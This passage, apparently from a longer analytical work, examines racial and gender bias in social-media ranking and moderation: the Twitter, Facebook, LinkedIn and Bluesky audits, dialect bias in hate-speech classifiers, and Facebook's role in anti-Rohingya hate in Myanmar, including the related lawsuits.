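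Both remedies assume that what users say on reflection is a better guide than their behaviour. A platform might reply that people say they want serious news and then enjoy gossip, and that it is not the company's place to overrule them. That objection is reasonable when applied to people's taste for gossip, but weaker when applied to a racial gap that users show no sign of wanting and that disadvantages the author of the post.

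### Twitter's comparison of counties

Twitter could measure authors' reach directly because it had a record of every post it had shown, but it had no data on users' race. In *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline*, Belli, Yee and colleagues (2022) dealt with this by assigning each American user to the county where they logged in most often and using the census to see who lived there. The researchers were all Twitter employees except one, who was a paid consultant to the company.

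The audit covered tens of millions of people who posted between 1 and 9 September 2021. For each, the researchers counted how many readers had seen the posts in the ranked timeline and adjusted for how much the person posted and how many followers they had:

$$\text{normalized impressions}=\frac{\text{unique impressions}}{(1+\text{posts})\times(1+\text{followers})}$$

Someone with 99 followers who wrote nine posts and received 400 impressions would get a score of 400/(10 × 100) = 0.4. The researchers called a user amplified if their score was above the median for American users. They then tested whether counties with larger Black or white populations had a larger share of amplified users.

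| | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black share of population | 0.052 | 0.032 to 0.073 | 0.8% |
| White share of population | −0.145 | −0.161 to −0.129 | 9.5% |

(These estimates give more weight to counties with more Twitter users. With equal weights, the coefficient for the Black share is nearly the same, at 0.059, and the one for the white share is less than half as large, at −0.066.)

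The first coefficient means that a county with a Black population share 20 percentage points higher than another's would have about one percentage point more amplified users. A county with a white share 20 points higher would have about three points fewer. Belli and colleagues wrote that the association with the Black population was not significant, but their interval excludes zero. It would be more accurate to call it significant but tiny, since the Black share explains less than 1% of the variation between counties.

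In a second analysis, the researchers split the counties at the median and compared the distributions of amplified users in the two halves. This adds little, because the measure they used shows how far two distributions differ, not which is higher. The averages they printed for the two halves, about 30 and 32 for the Black population, are evidently the number of counties per bar of a histogram (1,519 and 1,580 counties divided among 50 bars), though they look like percentages of amplified users.

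These results do not show that Twitter's ranking favoured Black users, because a pattern across counties can be the reverse of the pattern among the people in them. In this invented example, each county has 1,000 users.

| | Black users amplified | White users amplified | All users amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| County A, 10% Black | 45 of 100 (45%) | 459 of 900 (51%) | 50.4% |
| County B, 50% Black | 240 of 500 (48%) | 285 of 500 (57%) | 52.5% |

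The county with more Black residents has more amplified users, by almost exactly the amount that Twitter's coefficient predicts. But in both counties, Black users are less likely than white users to be amplified. Something else about County B makes everyone there more likely to be amplified. It might be a city with more events to post about, and Belli and colleagues did not adjust for whether counties were urban or rural. They said they could not tell whether their findings held for individuals.

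Adjusting for followers can also hide long-term effects of the ranking. If the ranking had been showing Black users' posts to fewer people for years, those users would have gained fewer followers, and dividing by followers would hide much of that loss. The researchers pointed out that a nine-day study cannot detect it either.

So the Twitter audit does not contradict the Facebook audit. Twitter might have ranked posts by a reader's own group higher without affecting county averages. The audit is evidence against a very large penalty for areas where many Black people live, and Belli and colleagues published the county data so that others could extend the analysis. A firmer answer would have required data on users' race. They noted that a company needs this data to look for bias, but that the surest way to prevent its misuse is not to collect it.

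### Image cropping and health information

Twitter's earlier and better-known test concerned the software that chose which part of a large photo to show in the timeline. In September 2020 users began posting images with a Black face and a white face far apart to see which one the preview would show, and many found that it showed the white one. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describes this as an audit that began by accident, when someone noticed the problem during ordinary use, and few of the people who joined in had relevant expertise.

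Twitter's researchers followed with a systematic test, *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), and confirmed that the software treated groups unequally. Part of the reason, similar to the problem with ranking, was that the software scored every point in a picture and centred the crop on the highest score, so a face that scored only slightly higher took the whole preview. The researchers recommended letting people decide how their own pictures appear, which removes the disparity without requiring agreement on how to measure it.

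The Markup also used its panel of more than 2,500 Facebook users, who automatically shared what appeared in their feeds, to study official information about COVID-19. Between December 2020 and March 2021, 3% of the Black panelists saw a sponsored post from a public health agency about vaccines or safety, compared with 6.6% of white, 6.7% of Latino and 9.5% of Asian panelists. Posts by the federal health department reached 1.5% of Black and 4.5% of white panelists.

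Sponsored posts are ads, so this finding is evidence about ad delivery more than about ranking. The agencies may also have targeted their ads by place or age, and the federal department did not answer questions about its targeting. Facebook objected that the panel was too small to represent its users. The panel did have few Black members; if there were 200, for example, 3% would be six people. The result gave health agencies a good reason to check who was seeing their ads, but it does not show why Black users saw fewer of them.

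### The LinkedIn tests

In late 2025 many women on LinkedIn changed the gender on their profiles to male, some also adding a new name or a false moustache, and reported that far more people saw their posts. One described a rise of 244%, according to *Women Swap Pronouns For He/Him, Add Fake Mustaches, Accuse LinkedIn Of Sexism*, a report by the news agency AFP that NDTV published. A female AFP reporter tried it too, and her posts gained thousands more views than in the week before. But The Independent reported that the reach of Cass Cooper, a Black writer, fell after she made the change, which she attributed to appearing as a Black man.

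Sakshi Jain, who leads LinkedIn's work on responsible AI, replied that the company's systems do not use age, race or gender to decide who sees a post. She added, in the statement quoted by Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn’s algorithm promote male profiles over female?*, that LinkedIn had tested a number of the posts and found that gender and pronouns had not affected their distribution.

The women's tests cannot settle the question, because reach on a social network swings widely from week to week for reasons unrelated to gender. If reach doubles by chance for one user in ten in any given week, and 1,000 women change their profiles, about 100 of them will see their reach double, and they are the ones most likely to post about it. Some women also had AI rewrite their profiles in the style of a man, so any real effect might have come from the wording.

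Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, looked for cases on the social network Bluesky where different people had posted exactly the same text at about the same time, and compared where the copies appeared in the top 50 of the same feed. In a third of the 64,853 sets they found, one copy made the top 50 and another didn't. The best predictor of which copy ranked higher was whether the feed had shown the author before. When a newcomer to a feed posted the same text as an author the feed had already shown, the newcomer's copy ranked lower 74% of the time, even if the newcomer had more followers. Some of these feeds may favour a list of chosen accounts, and most of the texts were headlines, hashtags and greetings. Still, if identical posts rank so differently on the same feed at the same moment, we can learn very little from comparing two different posts a week apart.

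LinkedIn's answer settles little either, because a model that isn't given gender can still infer it from proxies, as Facebook's Special Ad Audiences did. On LinkedIn, these might include a person's industry, contacts or way of writing. LinkedIn has not published its internal test, and changing the gender field would not detect this bias anyway, since everything else about the user stays the same. A better test would need hundreds of accounts posting the same texts at the same times, each randomly assigned a man's or a woman's name. Its result would soon be out of date, though. PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU powered ranking* (2026) reported that the company described in March 2026 how it had rebuilt its feed's ranking around large language models.

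### What auditors can obtain

Outsiders can still use the methods that Agan's team and The Markup used, which require only willing users. These methods are slow and expensive, and companies have sometimes obstructed them. Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting ads from volunteers' screens. Browser extensions also miss most of what people see, because nearly all users open Facebook on a phone.

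Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, who ran the paired tests of job and college ads, proposed a more direct method in 2023. An auditor would send a platform a sample post and a list of users whose race or sex the auditor already knows. The platform would compute how relevant its model considers the post to each user, add random noise to protect users' privacy, and return the scores. The auditor could then compare groups regardless of who had been online that day, and the company would not have to reveal its code. In one case they worked out, a test for bias in job ads, the noise meant the auditor needed about four times as many users for the same confidence. Nobody had yet tried the method with a platform's cooperation.

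LinkedIn has since allowed something similar. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) describes an audit in which four outside researchers sent queries to a system holding records of 70 million feed rankings. The system ran the queries on LinkedIn's side and returned only totals with noise added. The queries covered job ads and differences between industries, and the audit required LinkedIn's consent.

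The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, obliges the largest platforms to give data to researchers vetted by regulators. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for data that is not public. Their research must address risks within the EU, including discrimination, so the law is of limited help to anyone auditing the feeds of Black Americans. A similar American bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, would have had the National Science Foundation approve research projects, but it was still a proposal when Imana and colleagues wrote.

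A right to platforms' data would also not give auditors data on race, because platforms mostly do not hold it. Twitter's own staff had data on every impression but could not tell whether Black users got fewer of them. An auditor would have to supply the data on race, as Imana and colleagues suggest, or have the platform estimate race from names and postcodes, as Meta does for housing ads.

On Bluesky, researchers can test feeds without asking a company, because anyone can build a feed and offer it to users. In one such experiment, which Northwestern University described in May 2026, William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 Americans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest first, and one reduced the influence of the most extreme users. Compared with the newest-first feed, the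 engagement feed showed about 37% more political and morally outraged content before the election and nearly 80% more after it.

The researchers wrote the rankings themselves, so they knew exactly how each feed worked, and they assigned users to the feeds at random, so they could attribute these differences to the ranking. The study was about politics, and Bluesky's users lean left, but the same design would suit the question Agan and colleagues raised. One feed could learn from people's likes and another from what they say they want to see. If volunteers reported their race, researchers could measure how widely each feed shows each group's posts.

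## Hate speech on Facebook: minority users in the United States and the Rohingya in Myanmar

Feed ranking affects how many people see a post, while Facebook's rules on hate speech determine whether it stays up. For years the company enforced those rules the same way for every race, so an insult to white people counted as much as one to Black people. By 2019 its own researchers had concluded that this approach left the worst abuse of minorities online. Facebook faced a graver charge in Myanmar, where UN investigators and human rights groups accused it of helping to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, before and during the army's attacks on them in 2017.

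### What the software removed

In November 2021 the Washington Post reporters Dwoskin, Tiku and Timberg described internal documents from a two-year project that Facebook staff called "worst of the worst". In 2019 the project's researchers asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech by how harmful they were. Of the ten rated worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. Because the team expected resistance from executives, it also sought out white conservatives in Southern states, who largely agreed about which posts were worst.

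Facebook's software mostly found hate speech against white people and men. According to a document from April 2020, about 90% of the hate speech subject to removal expressed contempt or disgust for these groups or called them inferior, though it is unclear what period this covers. By contrast, 55% of the content that users reported as most harmful in 2019 was aimed at Black, Muslim, Jewish or LGBTQ people.

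The researchers traced the mismatch partly to the rules, which did not distinguish between targets. The software had also become good at catching common, fairly mild remarks such as "men are pigs" but missed rarer, nastier ones. Facebook did not let the software delete many slurs automatically, because it could not reliably tell an attack from friendly use among members of the group the slur refers to.

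In 2019, Facebook said publicly that its software caught more than 80% of hate speech. The company calculated this as a share of the posts it removed, so it left out hateful posts that stayed up. The invented figures below show how much hate speech such a percentage can leave out.

| | Posts | Removed by software | Removed after a user's report | Left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild insults to white people and men | 600 | 540 | 10 | 50 |
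| Severe attacks on minorities | 400 | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The software found 600 (80%) of the 750 posts that were removed, and 90% of the posts it found were aimed at white people and men. Yet half of the severe attacks stayed up, compared with 8% of the mild insults.

Nobody has published the real figures for the last column. The 90% in the internal document does not prove that the software was worse at spotting attacks on minorities, since the figure would be the same if the software spotted attacks on every group equally well and 90% of all hateful posts insulted white people and men. Users' reports make that unlikely for the most harmful posts, but they do not show what share of the attacks on each group the software missed.

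### What executives accepted and refused

In December 2019 the team proposed that the software automatically delete hate speech against only five groups: Black, Jewish, Muslim, LGBTQ and multiracial people. It would still delete direct threats against anyone, and moderators would still review whatever users reported. The researchers hoped to add other vulnerable groups later.

Joel Kaplan, then Facebook's head of global public policy, and other executives rejected most of this in February 2020. They thought the plan protected a few groups and left out others, such as Mexicans and women. A document prepared for Kaplan also contained a warning that some "conservative partners" might object, because they considered hatred of transgender people an expression of opinion. A spokesman, Andy Stone, told Dwoskin and colleagues that the full plan would have reduced automated removals of, for example,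 claims that women are inferior and expressions of contempt for multiracial people. The point about women is fair, but the other example is odd because multiracial people were one of the five groups.

The executives did agree to stop automatically removing the least harmful posts about white people, Americans and men. That change alone narrows the gap between groups without removing any more attacks on minorities, much as Meta could balance an ad's audience by showing it to fewer men. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020), in *Facebook is overhauling its hate speech algorithms*, reported that the company was also rebuilding the software to detect the worst language better, but that work was at an early stage.

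The executives' main objection resembles the objection to separate risk thresholds for Black and white defendants, that correcting an unequal result means treating people differently by race. Facebook could have avoided this problem by telling the software to look first for the kinds of post users rated most harmful, whoever the target was. Judging by the survey, this rule would mostly have protected minorities, and it would also have covered violent comments about Mexicans and women.

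Facebook did not share these findings with the civil rights auditors it had hired in 2018. Laura Murphy, who led the audit, said the company had told her it did not record which groups hate speech was aimed at.

### Removal of posts by Black users

Black users also complained that Facebook made the opposite error, mistaking their posts about racism for hate speech and suspending their accounts. Research on similar software suggests one possible cause.

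In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues studied tweets used to train hate-speech classifiers. Paid workers had labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neither. Sap's team estimated from the wording which tweets were in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. They found that workers had labelled those tweets offensive more often, and that classifiers trained on the labels did the same. One classifier wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English.

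This is a gap in false positive rates, like the one ProPublica found in COMPAS, and it raises the same question about whether the labels are accurate. The tweets may really have differed in how offensive they were. To test this, Sap and colleagues asked new workers to label tweets in the dialect, and told some of them that the author was probably Black or that the tweet was probably in African American English. Those workers called fewer of the tweets offensive, so at least some of the original labels came from people misreading a dialect they did not speak.

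Later studies qualified this finding but did not overturn it. Xuhui Zhou and colleagues (2021) found that standard methods for removing the bias from a trained classifier did little, and that correcting the labels was more promising. In 2022 Sap and another group reported that workers who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to object to anti-Black language. When Camille Harris and colleagues (2022) removed swear words from the tweets, the share flagged fell by roughly 20 to 30%. The problem is therefore partly that classifiers react to particular words, including some that Black speakers often use without hostility. None of these teams could test Facebook's own software.

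Oliver Haimson and colleagues (2021) surveyed social media users about removals. Political conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported losing posts or accounts more often than others. The removed posts that conservatives described often broke the rules, for example by containing misinformation or hate speech. Black participants often lost posts about racism or racial justice, and transgender participants often lost posts about queer life that a platform had classed as "adult". Many of the posts removed from these two groups either followed the rules or fell into a grey area.

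The surveys are limited because people described their own removed posts, and the researchers could not compare these with similar posts that stayed up. Even so, the results suggest that removal rates alone are a poor measure of moderation. Conservatives and Black users both had more removals than average, but a platform that applied its rules perfectly would still remove many of the conservatives' posts.

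### The changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that its software would concentrate on illegal and high-severity content, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For less severe violations, the company would act only after someone reported a post. Kaplan, by then head of global affairs, wrote that Meta had been removing millions of posts a day and that one or two in ten removals might have been mistakes.

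Meta rewrote its hate-speech rules at the same time. It still banned slurs and comparisons of people to animals, but now let users call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. The company justified this by citing political and religious debate about transgender and gay people. Although its executives had refused in 2020 to single out groups for more protection, the new exception specifically reduced protection for gender and sexual orientation.

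The changes could help or harm minority users. If the software used to delete too many harmless posts by Black and transgender people, they benefit now that it deletes posts less readily. But they also have to report more of the attacks on them themselves, and a hateful post in a closed group may never reach anyone inclined to report it. Meta said in May 2025 that mistaken removals in the United States had fallen by about half since the end of 2024, while bullying and harassment on Facebook had risen slightly. Those totals do not show which groups gained or lost. Meta's Oversight Board, the semi-independent body that reviews its moderation decisions, criticised the company in April 2025 for making the changes hastily and told it to assess their effect on human rights.

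### Three inquiries into Myanmar

Facebook's failures in the United States were mostly about which insults it left up, while in Myanmar they coincided with mass killing. From August 2017 the army attacked Rohingya villages in Rakhine State, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide in that operation, as ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026) reported.

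In August 2018, after interviewing hundreds of victims and witnesses, the UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar called the role of social media "significant". It described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate, in a country where most users thought of Facebook as the internet. The mission judged the company's response slow and ineffective, partly from its own experience. Its staff made four reports about a post that threatened a human rights defender, and each time Facebook answered that the post broke no rule. The mission did not claim to know how much violence the posts had caused, and it asked for an independent and thorough examination of that question.

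Facebook commissioned its own assessment from BSR, a business and human rights consultancy, which interviewed about 60 people. BSR concluded that Facebook had become a means for people seeking to spread hate and cause harm, and that posts had been linked to offline violence. It also stressed causes beyond the company's control, including weak courts and long-standing ethnic conflict. When Facebook published the assessment in November 2018, it admitted that "we weren't doing enough" to prevent such use, according to The Diplomat's *Meta Should Pay Reparations to Rohingya Refugees, Rights Group Says* (2022). This admission concerned moderation and prevention, and Facebook did not concede that its ranking had made things worse.

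Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) argued that Facebook's algorithms had actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya and that Meta "knew or should have known" this. On this view, Facebook had been more than a passive host that reacted too slowly, and hiring more moderators would not have been enough.

### How ranking could have spread the posts

Amnesty International alleges that Facebook amplifies posts that frighten or enrage people because its algorithm favours posts likely to get reactions. Such posts get many comments and shares, so Facebook shows them to more people, who react in turn. The people who write them see the attention and write more of the same. This can happen even if the algorithm has no rule that singles out the Rohingya.

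A small difference in reactions to two posts can quickly become a large difference in views. Suppose a false story about a Rohingya plot and a recipe for fish curry each start with 1,000 views. Every 100 views of the story lead to another 120, and every 100 views of the recipe lead to another 80. In the tenth round of new views, the story gets about 6,200 and the recipe about 110.

In 2014 activists in Myanmar, with Facebook's support, created a set of stickers that users could post under hateful messages to discourage them. The activists came to believe that the algorithm was counting the stickers as signs of interest and showing the messages to more people. Their account closely fits the alleged mechanism, but it is based on what they noticed, and nobody has published data on how far the messages spread with and without the stickers.

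More than 70% of the views of one video of Wirathu, a monk notorious for preaching against Muslims, came from Facebook suggesting it after another video, according to documents leaked by the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen (Fortune, 2022). This shows that Facebook's recommendations could carry his message to people who had not looked for it. However, the figure seems to date from after Facebook banned Wirathu in 2018, so it cannot be evidence about how Facebook ranked posts in 2017.

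In other leaked documents, researchers at the company warned in 2016 that its recommendation tools were making extremism worse, and in 2019 that features such as recommendations and ranking for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech flourished. These were general conclusions, and the second came two years after the massacres. They are good evidence that Meta's staff took the mechanism seriously, but weaker evidence of how large its effect was in Myanmar.

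Meta said in response to Amnesty International that it supported efforts to hold the army accountable and that local civil society groups guided its safety work. The company had already removed the pages of the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, and other senior officers, and had increased its Burmese-speaking reviewers from a handful in 2015 to about 100 by the end of 2018. It refused a request from Rohingya refugees to pay for a $1 million education project in their camps.

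### Ranking among the other causes

Measuring the effect of ranking in Myanmar would require comparing people who saw a ranked feed with similar people who saw the same posts in chronological order. Nobody ran such an experiment there. The closest one took place in the United States around the 2020 election, when Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave some consenting Facebook users a chronological feed. These users saw less uncivil language and fewer slurs than people with the normal feed, but the two groups' political attitudes hardly differed after three months.

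That supports the first step of Amnesty's argument, that ranking for engagement shows people more abuse, but not the last step, that seeing abuse leads people to act on it. However, the Americans in the study were not living through an army campaign, and three months is short compared with years of propaganda. More direct evidence on violence comes from Germany, where Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2021) found that attacks on refugees rose with anti-refugee posts on Facebook, especially in towns where more people used it, and that the link weakened during Facebook and internet outages. Their result concerns access to the whole platform, so it cannot separate the effect of ranking from that of the posts themselves.

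In Myanmar, the effect of ranking is hard to separate from at least two other causes of the spread of hate speech. One is the lack of moderation. A hateful post that Facebook should have deleted keeps gaining readers, and in the records this looks the same as amplification. The other is the state's own use of Facebook. *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*, from the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, describes The Gambia's allegation, based on the work of UN investigators, that the army produced and spread anti-Rohingya posts on Facebook. In 2024 those investigators linked 43 Facebook pages to the army, including some that seemed to be about celebrities and entertainment. An army with that many pages and a large following could have reached millions of people even through an unranked feed.

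The international court appears to have accepted much of this. LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026) reports that the court found hate speech had contributed to genocidal acts. According to the judgment, as quoted in a post by the German journalist Björn Staschen (2026), the army "broadly spread hatred of the Rohingya" through its network on Facebook. But because the case was against Myanmar, the court did not need to decide whether Meta was responsible or whether the algorithm had mattered.

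In October 2026 attackers threw Molotov cocktails at a Rohingya settlement in Johor, Malaysia, after two clips went viral on Facebook. Police believe the clips triggered the attack. According to New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026), bots and fake accounts had been spreading AI-generated anti-Rohingya videos for months. Although the attack came only days after the clips were posted, it is again unclear how many people saw them because Facebook promoted them and how many because of the fake accounts.

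There is strong evidence that hatred was widespread on Facebook, that people warned the company and that it responded badly. Ranking plausibly made the hatred spread further, but no one knows how much further, or whether fewer people would have died without it.

### The lawsuits

In 2021 Rohingya refugees sued Meta in California for at least $150 billion, arguing that Facebook was a defective product. The Independent reported in 2022 that the company faced a parallel claim in Britain.

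The first plaintiff fled Myanmar after soldiers detained her father in 2012, only a year after Facebook arrived. Meta argued that she had shown no causal connection between the army's use of Facebook and what happened to him, according to MediaPost's *Judge Dismisses Complaint Against Facebook Over Rohingya Genocide*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had sued after the two-year time limit, so she did not have to rule on that argument.

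On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal for a different reason. It held in *Doe v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (available on FindLaw) that Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for other people's content, bars the claims. The plaintiffs had tried to avoid Section 230 by blaming Facebook's design, but the judges held that the harm still came from what users had posted and that, under the circuit's precedents, recommending posts is part of publishing them.

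The judges also noted that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from any others. Neutral treatment would not defeat a disparate-impact claim, but here it helped Meta win. The plaintiffs' one argument that did not depend on ranking was that users could report posts only through an English-language form. The Ninth Circuit had allowed a claim against Twitter over a faulty reporting tool the year before. But the refugees' lawyers barely mentioned the form on appeal, and the judges treated the argument as abandoned.

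Two of the three judges thought the precedents were wrong. Marsha Berzon wrote that a recommendation is the platform's own message, and that without the precedents she would have ruled that Section 230 did not bar the claims. Ryan Nelson agreed that the circuit had stretched the immunity too far, but he doubted that Facebook counts as a "product" in law and thought its 2009 algorithm was too primitive for a good test case. The law professor Eric Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, objected that the panel could have ruled on the time limit and had taken up the immunity to criticise it.

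The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). Even if a court narrowed the immunity, the plaintiffs would still have to overcome the time limit and prove that Facebook's design, rather than the army's campaign, caused the attacks on their villages.
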